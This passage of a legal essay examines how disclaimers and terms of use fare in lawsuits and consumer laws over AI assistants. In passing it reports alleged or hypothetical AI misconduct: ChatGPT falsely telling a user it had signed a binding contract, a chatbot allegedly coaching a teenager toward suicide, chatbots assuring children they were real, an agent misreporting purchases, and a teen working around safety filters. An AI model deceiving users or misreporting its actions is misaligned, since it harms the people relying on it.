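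The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but says that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this kind of lawsuit can no longer succeed. He is also wary of the negligence finding, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. A commentary from the think tank AEI is more favourable, arguing that the result rewards companies for disclosing their products' faults. That argument seems right for warnings like the one Riehl received in the conversation itself. It is weaker for a sentence in the terms of use, which a company can include without informing anybody.

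The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* repeatedly referred to a reader in Riehl's position, so the ruling may not extend much beyond such readers. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, observes that the judge did not set a general test of what a reasonable AI user would believe. OpenAI would find it much harder to defend a case in which an employer who had rarely used ChatGPT asked it about a job applicant and believed the answer.

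### Why a warning defeats one claim and not another

Each kind of legal claim depends on different facts about the user, so the same disclaimer about errors can be decisive in one lawsuit and nearly useless in another.

| Claim | What the court asks | Effect of a warning that answers may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Would the reader have taken the statement as fact? | Can defeat the claim if the reader knew of the warning |
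| Negligent misrepresentation | Was it reasonable to rely on the statement? | Weakens the claim, depending on how specific the warning was |
| Breach of an implied warranty | Did the contract exclude the promise? | Adds little to an "as is" clause, which may defeat the claim |
| Fraud | Did the company know the statement was false? | Little, because it describes mistakes and not lies |
| Injury from a defective product | Was the design or the warning inadequate? | Little, unless it described the danger that caused the injury |

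If Air Canada's chatbot had warned above its answer that it often got fare rules wrong and that customers should check the linked page, Moffatt's reliance would have looked much less reasonable, and the airline might well have won. The same warning placed only in the tariff should not have affected what Moffatt believed, although it could still have mattered as a contract term.

OpenAI's terms do more than warn users about errors. They require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using them, and they deny that outputs represent OpenAI's views. These terms make some sense for a summary of a lawsuit, which the user can check against the original, but they suit an agent badly. By the time the subscriber reads that her ticket is refundable, the agent has already spent her money.

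The false message may have caused the loss. American rules generally require an airline to allow free cancellation within 24 hours of a direct booking made at least a week before departure. If the agent had reported the fare correctly, she might have cancelled that evening and lost nothing. A warning that outputs may be inaccurate gives her some reason to check the fare rules herself, but people delegate such purchases to avoid reading those rules. A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether she should have relied on the message.

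### A subscriber who "reasonably expected" the truth

A paying customer uses a phrase close to Keeton's in a complaint against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the case, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, which the owner of a bridal design business filed in federal court in northern California on July 7, 2026. The complaint's claims are only allegations so far. The case is before Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

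Craddock bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. She says ChatGPT drafted incomplete or inconsistent confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers, and that she thought her designs were better protected than they were. She pleads that she "reasonably expected" output that was "materially accurate, non-deceptive, and appropriately qualified", because OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an assistant and sold her access to it.

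She says that one night in July 2025 she questioned the chatbot about its truthfulness from midnight until 5 a.m. She asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it called an electronic signature, which it claimed was binding under a federal statute.

She claims negligent and intentional misrepresentation, violations of California and Colorado consumer protection laws, and breach of the contract the chatbot purported to sign. Her expectation matters to those claims because it helps show that OpenAI's presentation misled her. She is not asking the court to extend the insurance doctrine.

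The three parts of that expectation are not equally strong. Few judges will accept that a user in 2025 expected a chatbot's legal drafting to be accurate, and OpenAI specifically warns in its terms against treating outputs as a substitute for professional advice. An expectation that the assistant would qualify its advice is more plausible, though hard to prove from one document. Her best evidence of deception is the signature. If the transcript shows what she alleges, ChatGPT told a paying customer that it had bound OpenAI to a contract, which an ordinary warning about mistakes would not lead a user to expect.

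Her five hours of questioning are a problem for her, though, because OpenAI can say that by then she distrusted ChatGPT at least as much as Riehl did. She could answer that Riehl resolved his doubts through his own research, whereas ChatGPT resolved hers with another false assurance.

Craddock's contract claim looks weakest. The Arizona car dealer relied on an agent whom the insurer had sent to deal with customers, and people reasonably assume that such an agent can explain a policy. Craddock would need to show that OpenAI led her to believe its chatbot could sign contracts for the company, and selling a program that writes confidently in the first person is weak evidence of that.

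Whether any of this survives a motion to dismiss will probably depend on the warnings. The law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that a court would have to ask whether ChatGPT gave warnings and, if so, whether they were sufficient. Craddock alleges that OpenAI failed to warn her. If OpenAI's only relevant warning was in its terms, the court may have to decide whether terms she probably never opened can outweigh the marketing that persuaded her to subscribe.

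### Terms as a defence when someone has died

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also said he had deliberately worked around the safety filters.

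OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit also relied on its terms of use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists the provisions OpenAI cited: an age limit of 18, a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, a clause limiting liability, and the user's agreement that use is "at your sole risk". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, he objected that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including the teenager, Adam, for violating its terms. The family says OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its flattery and safety. The court does not appear to have ruled on the terms.

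The clauses are weaker than they look. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so it is doubtful that a 16-year-old can accept a risk by clicking to agree. In another case, a parent who sued in October 2026 on behalf of two children in Hawaii alleges that OpenAI's terms are void for minors under California law. A company that says its terms barred Adam from using its product is also in a weak position to enforce the other terms against him.

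OpenAI's ban on self-harm conversations supports the argument that the teenager misused the product, but it could also hurt the company's defense by showing that OpenAI foresaw such conversations. A teenager thinking about self-harm is also very unlikely to consult a usage policy.

Families' expectations were much simpler than anything in the contract. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued OpenAI after his 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. "We felt that our son is totally safe," Habib says in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

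#### Whether a chatbot is a product

If ChatGPT is legally a product, clauses that disclaim or limit liability matter much less. American courts generally don't let the seller of a defective product use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for physical injury. This rule reflects the same doubt about standard terms that moved Keeton, and it protects people whether or not they have read the disclaimer. The Uniform Commercial Code also presumes that a clause limiting compensation for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable.

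The main ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia alleged that her son Sewell's conversations on Character.AI had caused his death by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. The company argued that it provided a service, but the judge treated the chatbot as a product for the claims about specific features of its design. She also declined, at that stage, to treat its output as constitutionally protected speech.

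*Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, presents the ruling as settling that such a model is a product and that its output is not protected speech. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives a narrower and more accurate account. The judge ruled on the pleadings, assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

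Other courts are free to disagree. National Law Review compares two 2023 rulings on social media. A California state judge held that Facebook was more like a service and dismissed a design claim, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature separately. In its California filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

Under one test in California law, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker could foresee. A parent's assumption that a homework tool was safe would therefore be relevant evidence, and a user's foreseeable breach of the terms would not automatically excuse the company. But courts reserve this test for products that ordinary people understand well enough to judge. For more complicated products, they weigh the risks of the design against its benefits, which is close to the balancing that Feldman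 expects.

Developers may reply that nobody designed the particular answer that did the harm. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers did not know precisely why a model made its choices. Plaintiffs may not need that explanation, because they could run the same conversations through an earlier or later version of ChatGPT and show that one version handled them more safely. Models differed widely in Gray Swan's cheating tests, which suggests that such comparisons could reveal a good deal.

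The California cases will probably decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service before any other group of lawsuits against OpenAI does. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together about a dozen of them, including Raine's (coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and the question was still open.

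Some claims are outside the contract. A related federal lawsuit concerns a man who had used ChatGPT and who killed his mother and then himself. His agreement with OpenAI could hardly waive his mother's rights. A judge refused to dismiss or pause the lawsuit in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Even if Judge Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a product, the subscriber with the $900 ticket would still have to contend with OpenAI's disclaimers, because she has lost only money.

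### Why the terms so seldom face a judge

The cases that reach court are a poor sample of people's complaints. Families who have lost a child can find lawyers, and their claims depend least on the contract. A subscriber whose holiday was spoiled has a claim that depends most on the contract, but will probably never sue. By Bernard and Hendrix's count in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), private plaintiffs filed five new complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it that same week. But a growing number of lawsuits does not mean that many of them will test an "as is" clause.

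Many AI companies' terms include an arbitration clause. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind anyone outside the case, so many users could defeat the same disclaimer without others hearing of it.

Two recent rulings against xAI show how a user can escape such a clause. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) describes the case of Devin Rose, who opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 for a month of the premium version that July. He alleges that it wasn't clear the subscription would renew, that he couldn't cancel it, and that xAI charged him for three more months.

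xAI argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he opened the account. On October 22, 2026, Judge Noël Wise disagreed, because the notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up page, well below the buttons. Rose had clicked the second of four buttons and had no reason to read on. Wise adopted the reasoning of another judge, who in August had refused to enforce xAI's choice of court against a different user for the same reason. That user had brought a privacy suit, which xAI wanted to move to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

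Neither judge decided whether xAI had done anything wrong, but the reasoning could apply beyond arbitration. If Rose had no adequate notice of the terms, he presumably did not agree to the disclaimers in them either. For users, this argument is stronger than the ambiguity form of the insurance doctrine because it removes all the terms, including the clear ones. But a company can easily defeat it by making users tick a box or press a button acknowledging the terms, since appeal courts have upheld such notices. xAI could do this for new customers, though almost nobody would think about the box before ticking it.

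Small sums are a separate obstacle. Rose's three disputed payments total $90, which wouldn't cover an hour of most lawyers' time. If 100,000 subscribers had each lost $90, a class action would be worth $9 million, and a lawyer might take it. But if a court enforced a class waiver, each subscriber would be left with a $90 claim. Small claims courts and tribunals are cheaper, but neither side prepares much for them. Air Canada's terms went untested because the airline, defending an $880 claim, did not file its tariff.

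*Walters* shows how expensive and slow it can be to litigate a case to judgment. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms, by Goldman's count, and the lawsuit lasted from 2023 to 2025 even though the plaintiff had suffered no loss. A company that expects to face the same legal question many times also has a reason to settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it should win. The settlement in *Garcia* and the judgment in *Walters* fit that pattern, though two cases don't prove it. Judgments may therefore make disclaimers look more effective than they are.

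The next direct test may concern privacy. A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI over the disclosure of her information, and in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that all her claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which state that third parties may receive users' prompts. To decide the motion, the judge may have to say whether a user who clicked through those documents agreed to a term that, if she is like most people, she did not know was there.

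## Laws that already protect expectations against the terms

American judges are still deciding, case by case, how much users give up by clicking "agree". The European Union has settled much of that question by statute. Contracts cannot override its consumer laws, and two of the most important set standards based directly on what people may expect. American law restricts the terms themselves less, but regulators can sue a company over the impression it creates, regardless of its terms.

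### What a European user may reasonably expect

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), applies to apps, online software and similar services. As a directive, it sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. Those laws have applied since January 1, 2022, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/770*.

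Article 8, *Objective requirements for conformity*, sets a standard of quality in addition to anything the contract promises. A service must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and it must have the qualities and performance features that are normal for its type and "which the consumer may reasonably expect". A court judges what is reasonable to expect by considering the nature of the service and the company's public statements, including its advertising. The company is responsible for a statement unless it shows that it could not reasonably have known of it, that it had corrected it just as publicly before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the customer's decision.

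This is Keeton's idea in statutory form. His rule was hard to apply to AI because striking out a disclaimer in America may leave the user with nothing to enforce. The directive solves this problem by supplying the obligation, and a merger clause cannot exclude the advertising. A behaviour specification would also count as a public statement, although the company could argue that it didn't influence a customer who had never heard of it.

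The directive's weak point is the word "normal", because a feature has to be both normal for the type of service and reasonable to expect. If every assistant on the market misreported its purchases, a developer could argue that accurate reports were not normal. The directive therefore shares some of the problems of a survey of what users expect.

#### Would "may make mistakes" be enough?

A company can depart from these requirements only under Article 8(5). It must specifically inform the customer, when they make the contract, that a particular characteristic falls short of the standard. The customer must then accept that shortfall expressly and separately.

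A general notice that an assistant may make mistakes fails on nearly every point. It names no particular characteristic and doesn't tell the user that anything falls below the normal standard. If the notice is in the terms, the user accepts it with the same click as everything else, and if it's a line under the message box, the user never accepts it.

However, the notice may not need to meet Article 8(5). People generally know that chatbots make mistakes, so an ordinary error rate probably doesn't breach the standard, and the notice is some evidence of that. Suppose most assistants misstate 3% of airline fare rules and one misstates 20%. The notice helps the makers of the 3% assistants, though they hardly need it, but it does little for the maker of the other because a 20% error rate isn't ordinary.

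To excuse an assistant that misreports its own work, a developer would need something like a separate box reading "I accept that this assistant may tell me it has checked something when it has not". Keeton's exception would require nearly the same warning at sign-up.

#### Free users

The directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. One example in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, is a social media user whose name and email address the company uses for some other purpose.

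A free ChatGPT user probably qualifies for the directive's protection by default. OpenAI uses people's conversations to improve its models unless they switch this off, and training future models is a different purpose from answering their questions. OpenAI could argue that better models are part of the service, but on that reasoning the exception would cover almost anything. Oddly, a cautious free user who switches off training may lose the protection, unless the company uses her data for something else, such as marketing.

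Both paying and free users have modest remedies. The company must first fix the service. If it doesn't, a paying customer can get part of the price back or end the contract, while a free user can only end it. If an agent misreported purchases for three months and a court decided that this made the service worth 30% less, a subscriber paying $20 a month would get $18 back. Whether the subscriber could also recover a loss on a $900 plane ticket depends on national law, because ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* lists compensation for detriment among the things the directive leaves to national law.

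### Unfair terms and surprising terms

If national law does allow her to claim the $900, the cap on damages is the next obstacle. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term like this cap does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly and clauses that let the company change the service without a valid reason stated in the contract. A court cannot apply the unfairness test to the price or the main subject of the contract if those terms are plainly worded.

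In *Aziz*, a Spanish mortgage case from 2013, the EU's Court of Justice explained how national judges should assess good faith. They should ask whether a company that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This resembles the test in section 211(3) of the American Restatement, which is whether the company had reason to believe the customer would have refused the contract. But the European test is easier for a consumer to meet, because someone who would have signed anyway, for lack of a better offer, might still have rejected the clause if they could have bargained over it.

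The court has also held that national judges must raise unfairness themselves if the consumer doesn't, and may not rewrite an unfair term to make it fair. If OpenAI's cap were unfair at $240, a judge could not raise it to $1,000 and would have to disregard it, which gives a company some reason to set a moderate cap.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms of the six assistants they studied are probably not in good faith and are imbalanced enough to be potentially unfair. They also cite earlier research that found the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter unlikely to pass the directive's test. Only a court or an authority can decide whether such terms are unfair. Mandatory rules evidently don't stop companies from printing terms that contradict them, since the six companies were still disclaiming quality almost four years after the Digital Content Directive took effect.

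#### The German rule on surprise

Section 305c of the German Civil Code comes closest to what the Iowa and Minnesota judges did in the burglary cases. Under it, a standard term does not become part of the contract if the circumstances, especially the contract's outward appearance, make the term so unusual that the customer need not expect it. A clause can be surprising because of its content or because the company put it in an unlikely place, such as under a misleading heading. A German judge could have rejected the insurer's definition of burglary on page three without deciding whether an insurer may exclude burglaries by skilled burglars.

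A company can remove the surprise by drawing the customer's attention to the term, as in Keeton's exception. The same section includes contra proferentem as a separate rule, so German lawyers can challenge a surprising term without arguing that it is ambiguous.

OpenAI's term making users responsible for transactions might pass this test, since people broadly expect to pay for what they order. A term allowing the assistant to recommend whichever hotel had paid, without telling the user, would be much more likely to fail. When a German court removes a term, ordinary law applies in its place, which now includes the quality standard from the Digital Content Directive.

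#### Britain and what the trader says

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the Digital Content Directive. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, judged partly by its price and by public statements about it, but this generally applies only if the consumer has paid for the content. The act has separate rules for services, and these may be a better fit than the content rules for an agent that runs errands.

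Under section 50, anything the trader says or writes to the consumer about itself or its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when signing up or making a later decision about the service. The Arizona car dealer needed years of litigation to get a court to consider what the insurer's agent had told him, while a consumer in his position in Britain could rely on the statute from the start.

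Section 50 could also apply to what the chatbot writes. If ChatGPT told a British subscriber that OpenAI refunds mistaken purchases, and she used its agent for that reason, she could argue that the promise had become part of her contract. OpenAI would have to argue that its chatbot does not write on its behalf, which is roughly what Air Canada argued without success. No British court appears to have decided the point. The statute gives OpenAI a better reply, because a statement counts subject to any qualification the trader gave on the same occasion. A warning next to the answer might qualify it, but a sentence in the terms she accepted a year earlier would not.

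The message about the refundable fare is harder to classify because it describes an airline's ticket, but an agent's report on what it has just bought is arguably a statement about the service. She could also claim under section 49 that the company had not performed the service with reasonable care and skill. A trader cannot exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price the customer paid. OpenAI's cap allows at least that much, so to recover more she would have to persuade a judge that the cap was unfair.

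### When software injures someone

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, goes further than any of these laws for one kind of harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected that date by one day in May. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9 as the deadline for national laws. For existing assistants, whether the directive applies may depend largely on whether a new model or a major update counts as a new product.

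The EU Product Liability Directive defines software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) describes its scope as including software as a service and AI systems. In the United States, whether software is a product is still in dispute. OpenAI told a Florida court in October that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

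A product is defective if it falls short of "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or of the safety standards set by law. The statute uses the normative sense of expectations, so users who have grown used to dangerous chatbots are still entitled to safe ones. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

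Under Article 15, no contract may exclude or limit the company's liability to the injured person, so "at your own risk" has no effect on these claims. A developer could still try to reduce what it owes by proving that the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI might again argue that a user broke its rules.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect, which is hard when the developer holds all the logs. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove it. But a company escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.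 Developers may rely on this defense often, since nobody can predict everything a model will do.

The directive's largest limit is that it covers only certain kinds of damage: death and injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, the owner could claim, but a wedding photographer who lost her business files could not. The directive also excludes financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage, so the subscriber with the $900 ticket gets nothing from it.

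### Misleading people, whatever the terms say

The laws described so far give rights to customers. Another group forbids companies to mislead the public, and regulators do most of the enforcing.

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The regulator thus treated the risk of error as something users must know before they rely on an answer, and did not accept a notice that few of them would take in.

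A clear warning protects the company that gives it as well as the user. After DeepSeek's new warnings, an Italian user will find it harder to claim that she expected accurate answers. But the warnings shouldn't make it harder to claim that she expected the chatbot not to favour a paying advertiser. EU law on unfair commercial practices already prohibits companies outright from showing paid placements in search results without clearly disclosing the payment. It is debatable whether an assistant's answer to "find me a hotel" is a search result, but it would be strange if the rule applied to a list of ten links and not to a single recommendation.

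The American equivalent is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choices. The commission judges the overall impression and does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading message.

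In 2006 a federal appeals court applied this to a company called Cyberspace.com, which had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, to small businesses and individuals. According to small print on the back, anyone who cashed a cheque agreed to pay monthly for internet access. The company billed about 225,000 people and businesses, and fewer than 1% of them ever used the service. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was accurate. The signatures would have been the company's best argument in a contract case, but here the evidence against it was that people had not realized what they were signing.

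The commission has used the same law against DoNotPay, an AI company that advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission made its order final in 2025. An advertisement saying that an assistant works only for its user could be challenged in the same way if the assistant also took commissions, and a disclosure in the terms of use would be a poor defence.

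But individuals cannot sue under the act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the commission to win refunds for consumers. The states have most of the practical power. They have their own deception laws, many of which let consumers sue.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking Florida's deception statute, and also claims negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The statute bans any representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Florida's Supreme Court has refused to let policyholders rely on their reasonable expectations because this would cause uncertainty, but the statute requires the state's judges to apply a rather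 similar test to every business that advertises there.

The state's evidence on reliability is OpenAI's marketing. The complaint objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business don't disclose that it can be wrong. It also quotes Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a team of PhD-level experts. It contrasts this marketing with a study in which chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. OpenAI's obvious answer is that ChatGPT's screen has long warned users about mistakes. The state can reply that an advertisement that misleads people into signing up is deceptive even if they learn the truth afterwards, a principle the FTC's policy statement also recognises.

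The most serious allegations concern safety, especially for teenagers. Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe by default for teens while knowing of the dangers. In its design claim, the state uses the ordinary consumer's expectations as the test, and argues that people who use a chatbot for conversation would not expect it to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. OpenAI disputes similar allegations elsewhere.

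Florida claims in its complaint that OpenAI acted unconscionably, partly because it offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The complaint defines unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice together with unreasonable contract terms, but it identifies no unreasonable term. Florida objects instead that OpenAI misled people about safety and had too few safeguards. So even if Florida won this claim, the "as is" clause and the cap on damages might well remain in place.

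Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, along with damages and a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. The total penalty would depend mostly on what a judge counts as one violation. If each advertisement counts as one, 50 advertisements would bring at most $500,000 in penalties, but if each person misled counts as one, 50,000 people would raise the maximum to $500 million.

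In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. A ban on new models goes far beyond correcting a false impression, so a judge could easily refuse it and still let the deception claim proceed.

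Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit will probably serve as a model for other plaintiffs whether or not it succeeds. Kentucky had sued Character.AI earlier in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by two defence lawyers, calls that the first state action against an AI chatbot. Among other things, Kentucky alleges that the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real. The duty at issue is the clearest in the baseline, and Kentucky is trying to enforce it through ordinary consumer law.

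### Bills and penalties

Some new statutes impose that duty directly. California requires the makers of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial, and the EU's AI Act requires something similar of most systems that talk to people. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That would partly fill the gap in fraud law where a program produces a false statement and nobody at the company knows.

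Congress has moved more slowly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, create a federal claim against their developers, and restrict the use of contract terms to escape liability. A bill that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley introduced two months earlier would create a federal claim for misuse of personal data and copyrighted work, and would void mandatory arbitration clauses and class action waivers for those claims. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

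Newman and Sawicki support the second bill's restrictions on arbitration clauses but think the bill is too narrow, because their study found many other ways to defeat a claim. If a state banned only class action waivers, companies could still exclude negligence claims, cap damages at $100 and require users to sue in the company's home courts without a jury. They think state legislatures are more likely to act than Congress, and that letting individuals sue would make up for the small budgets of attorneys general.

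They are sceptical of laws that merely require better consent, because disclosure seldom helps consumers and may hurt them by giving companies a clear way to make a harsh term enforceable. The same objection applies to Keeton's exception. If a developer could end its duty of honesty with one more tick box, many people would tick it. The best answer is that companies would be too embarrassed to give some warnings, but that works only for the worst terms.

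Newman and Sawicki therefore want legislators to void certain one-sided terms and to penalise companies that combine several of them. Their evidence comes from employment law. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and workers often obeyed them. Some states now fine employers for each worker who receives a void agreement. A penalty could also be a presumption that the company is liable.

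The makers of AI assistants disclaim quality in Europe despite the law there, which is some support for fining companies that use unenforceable terms. But a company should know in advance which terms will get it fined. Newman and Sawicki themselves say it is unclear whether courts will enforce the broadest AI disclaimers, and it would be harsh to fine a company for guessing wrong. Legislators would need to list the forbidden clauses, as German law does for consumer contracts.

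American regulators could write such a list, as the Federal Trade Commission did decades ago for some clauses in consumer loans. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule against clauses that waive consumer protection laws or let a company rewrite its contract at will. It withdrew the proposal within months, after its leadership changed.

### Compared with a rule made by judges

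| Rule | What it protects | How a company can avoid it | Who enforces it | The $900 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | Normal quality that users may reasonably expect | Separate acceptance of a specific shortfall | Mainly the consumer | Part of the subscription price; the rest depends on national law |
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive | Fair standard terms | By negotiating the term individually | Consumers, consumer groups and authorities | May remove the cap |
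| Consumer Rights Act (UK) | Care and skill, and what the trader says about its service | By qualifying the statement when making it | Consumers and regulators | Possibly the full loss |
| Product Liability Directive | Safety | It can't by contract | The injured person | Nothing |
| FTC Act | Freedom from deception | By correcting the impression | The commission | Nothing directly |
| Keeton's rule, strong form | The expectations of an ordinary customer | By pointing out the limit at the sale | A customer who sues | Removes terms but may leave no claim |

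Statutes are more predictable where they name a clause or a practice. A developer can read that it may not exclude liability for an injury and plan accordingly, whereas under Keeton's rule it learns the standard only after losing a case. Phrases such as "reasonably expect" and "good faith" are as vague in a directive as in a judgment, but the EU's Court of Justice can settle a directive's meaning for every member state. The fifty American state supreme courts can disagree with one another, as they did over the insurance doctrine.

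The statutes only partly cover an assistant's conduct. Most of the European rules concern quality, safety or the contract's wording. Separate laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial and ban hidden payments for ranking. None of these laws squarely forbids an agent to misreport what it has done, although accurate reporting is the duty that matters most to the subscriber. She would have to fit her complaint into the British rule on statements, the European rule on normal quality, or a deception law that regulators wrote with advertisements in mind. A judge applying a broad principle could cover new conduct sooner than a legislature could, but only once somebody brought the right case.

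The statutes' clearest advantage over Keeton's rule is enforcement. The rule helps only customers who sue, while a regulator can act without a client and isn't bound by an arbitration clause it never signed. European consumer groups can also ask a court to stop a company from using an unfair term before anyone has lost money. But regulators choose their cases, and so far they have mostly chosen ones about children's safety and warnings about false answers. They probably wouldn't act on a $900 mistake by a shopping agent until it had happened to many people.
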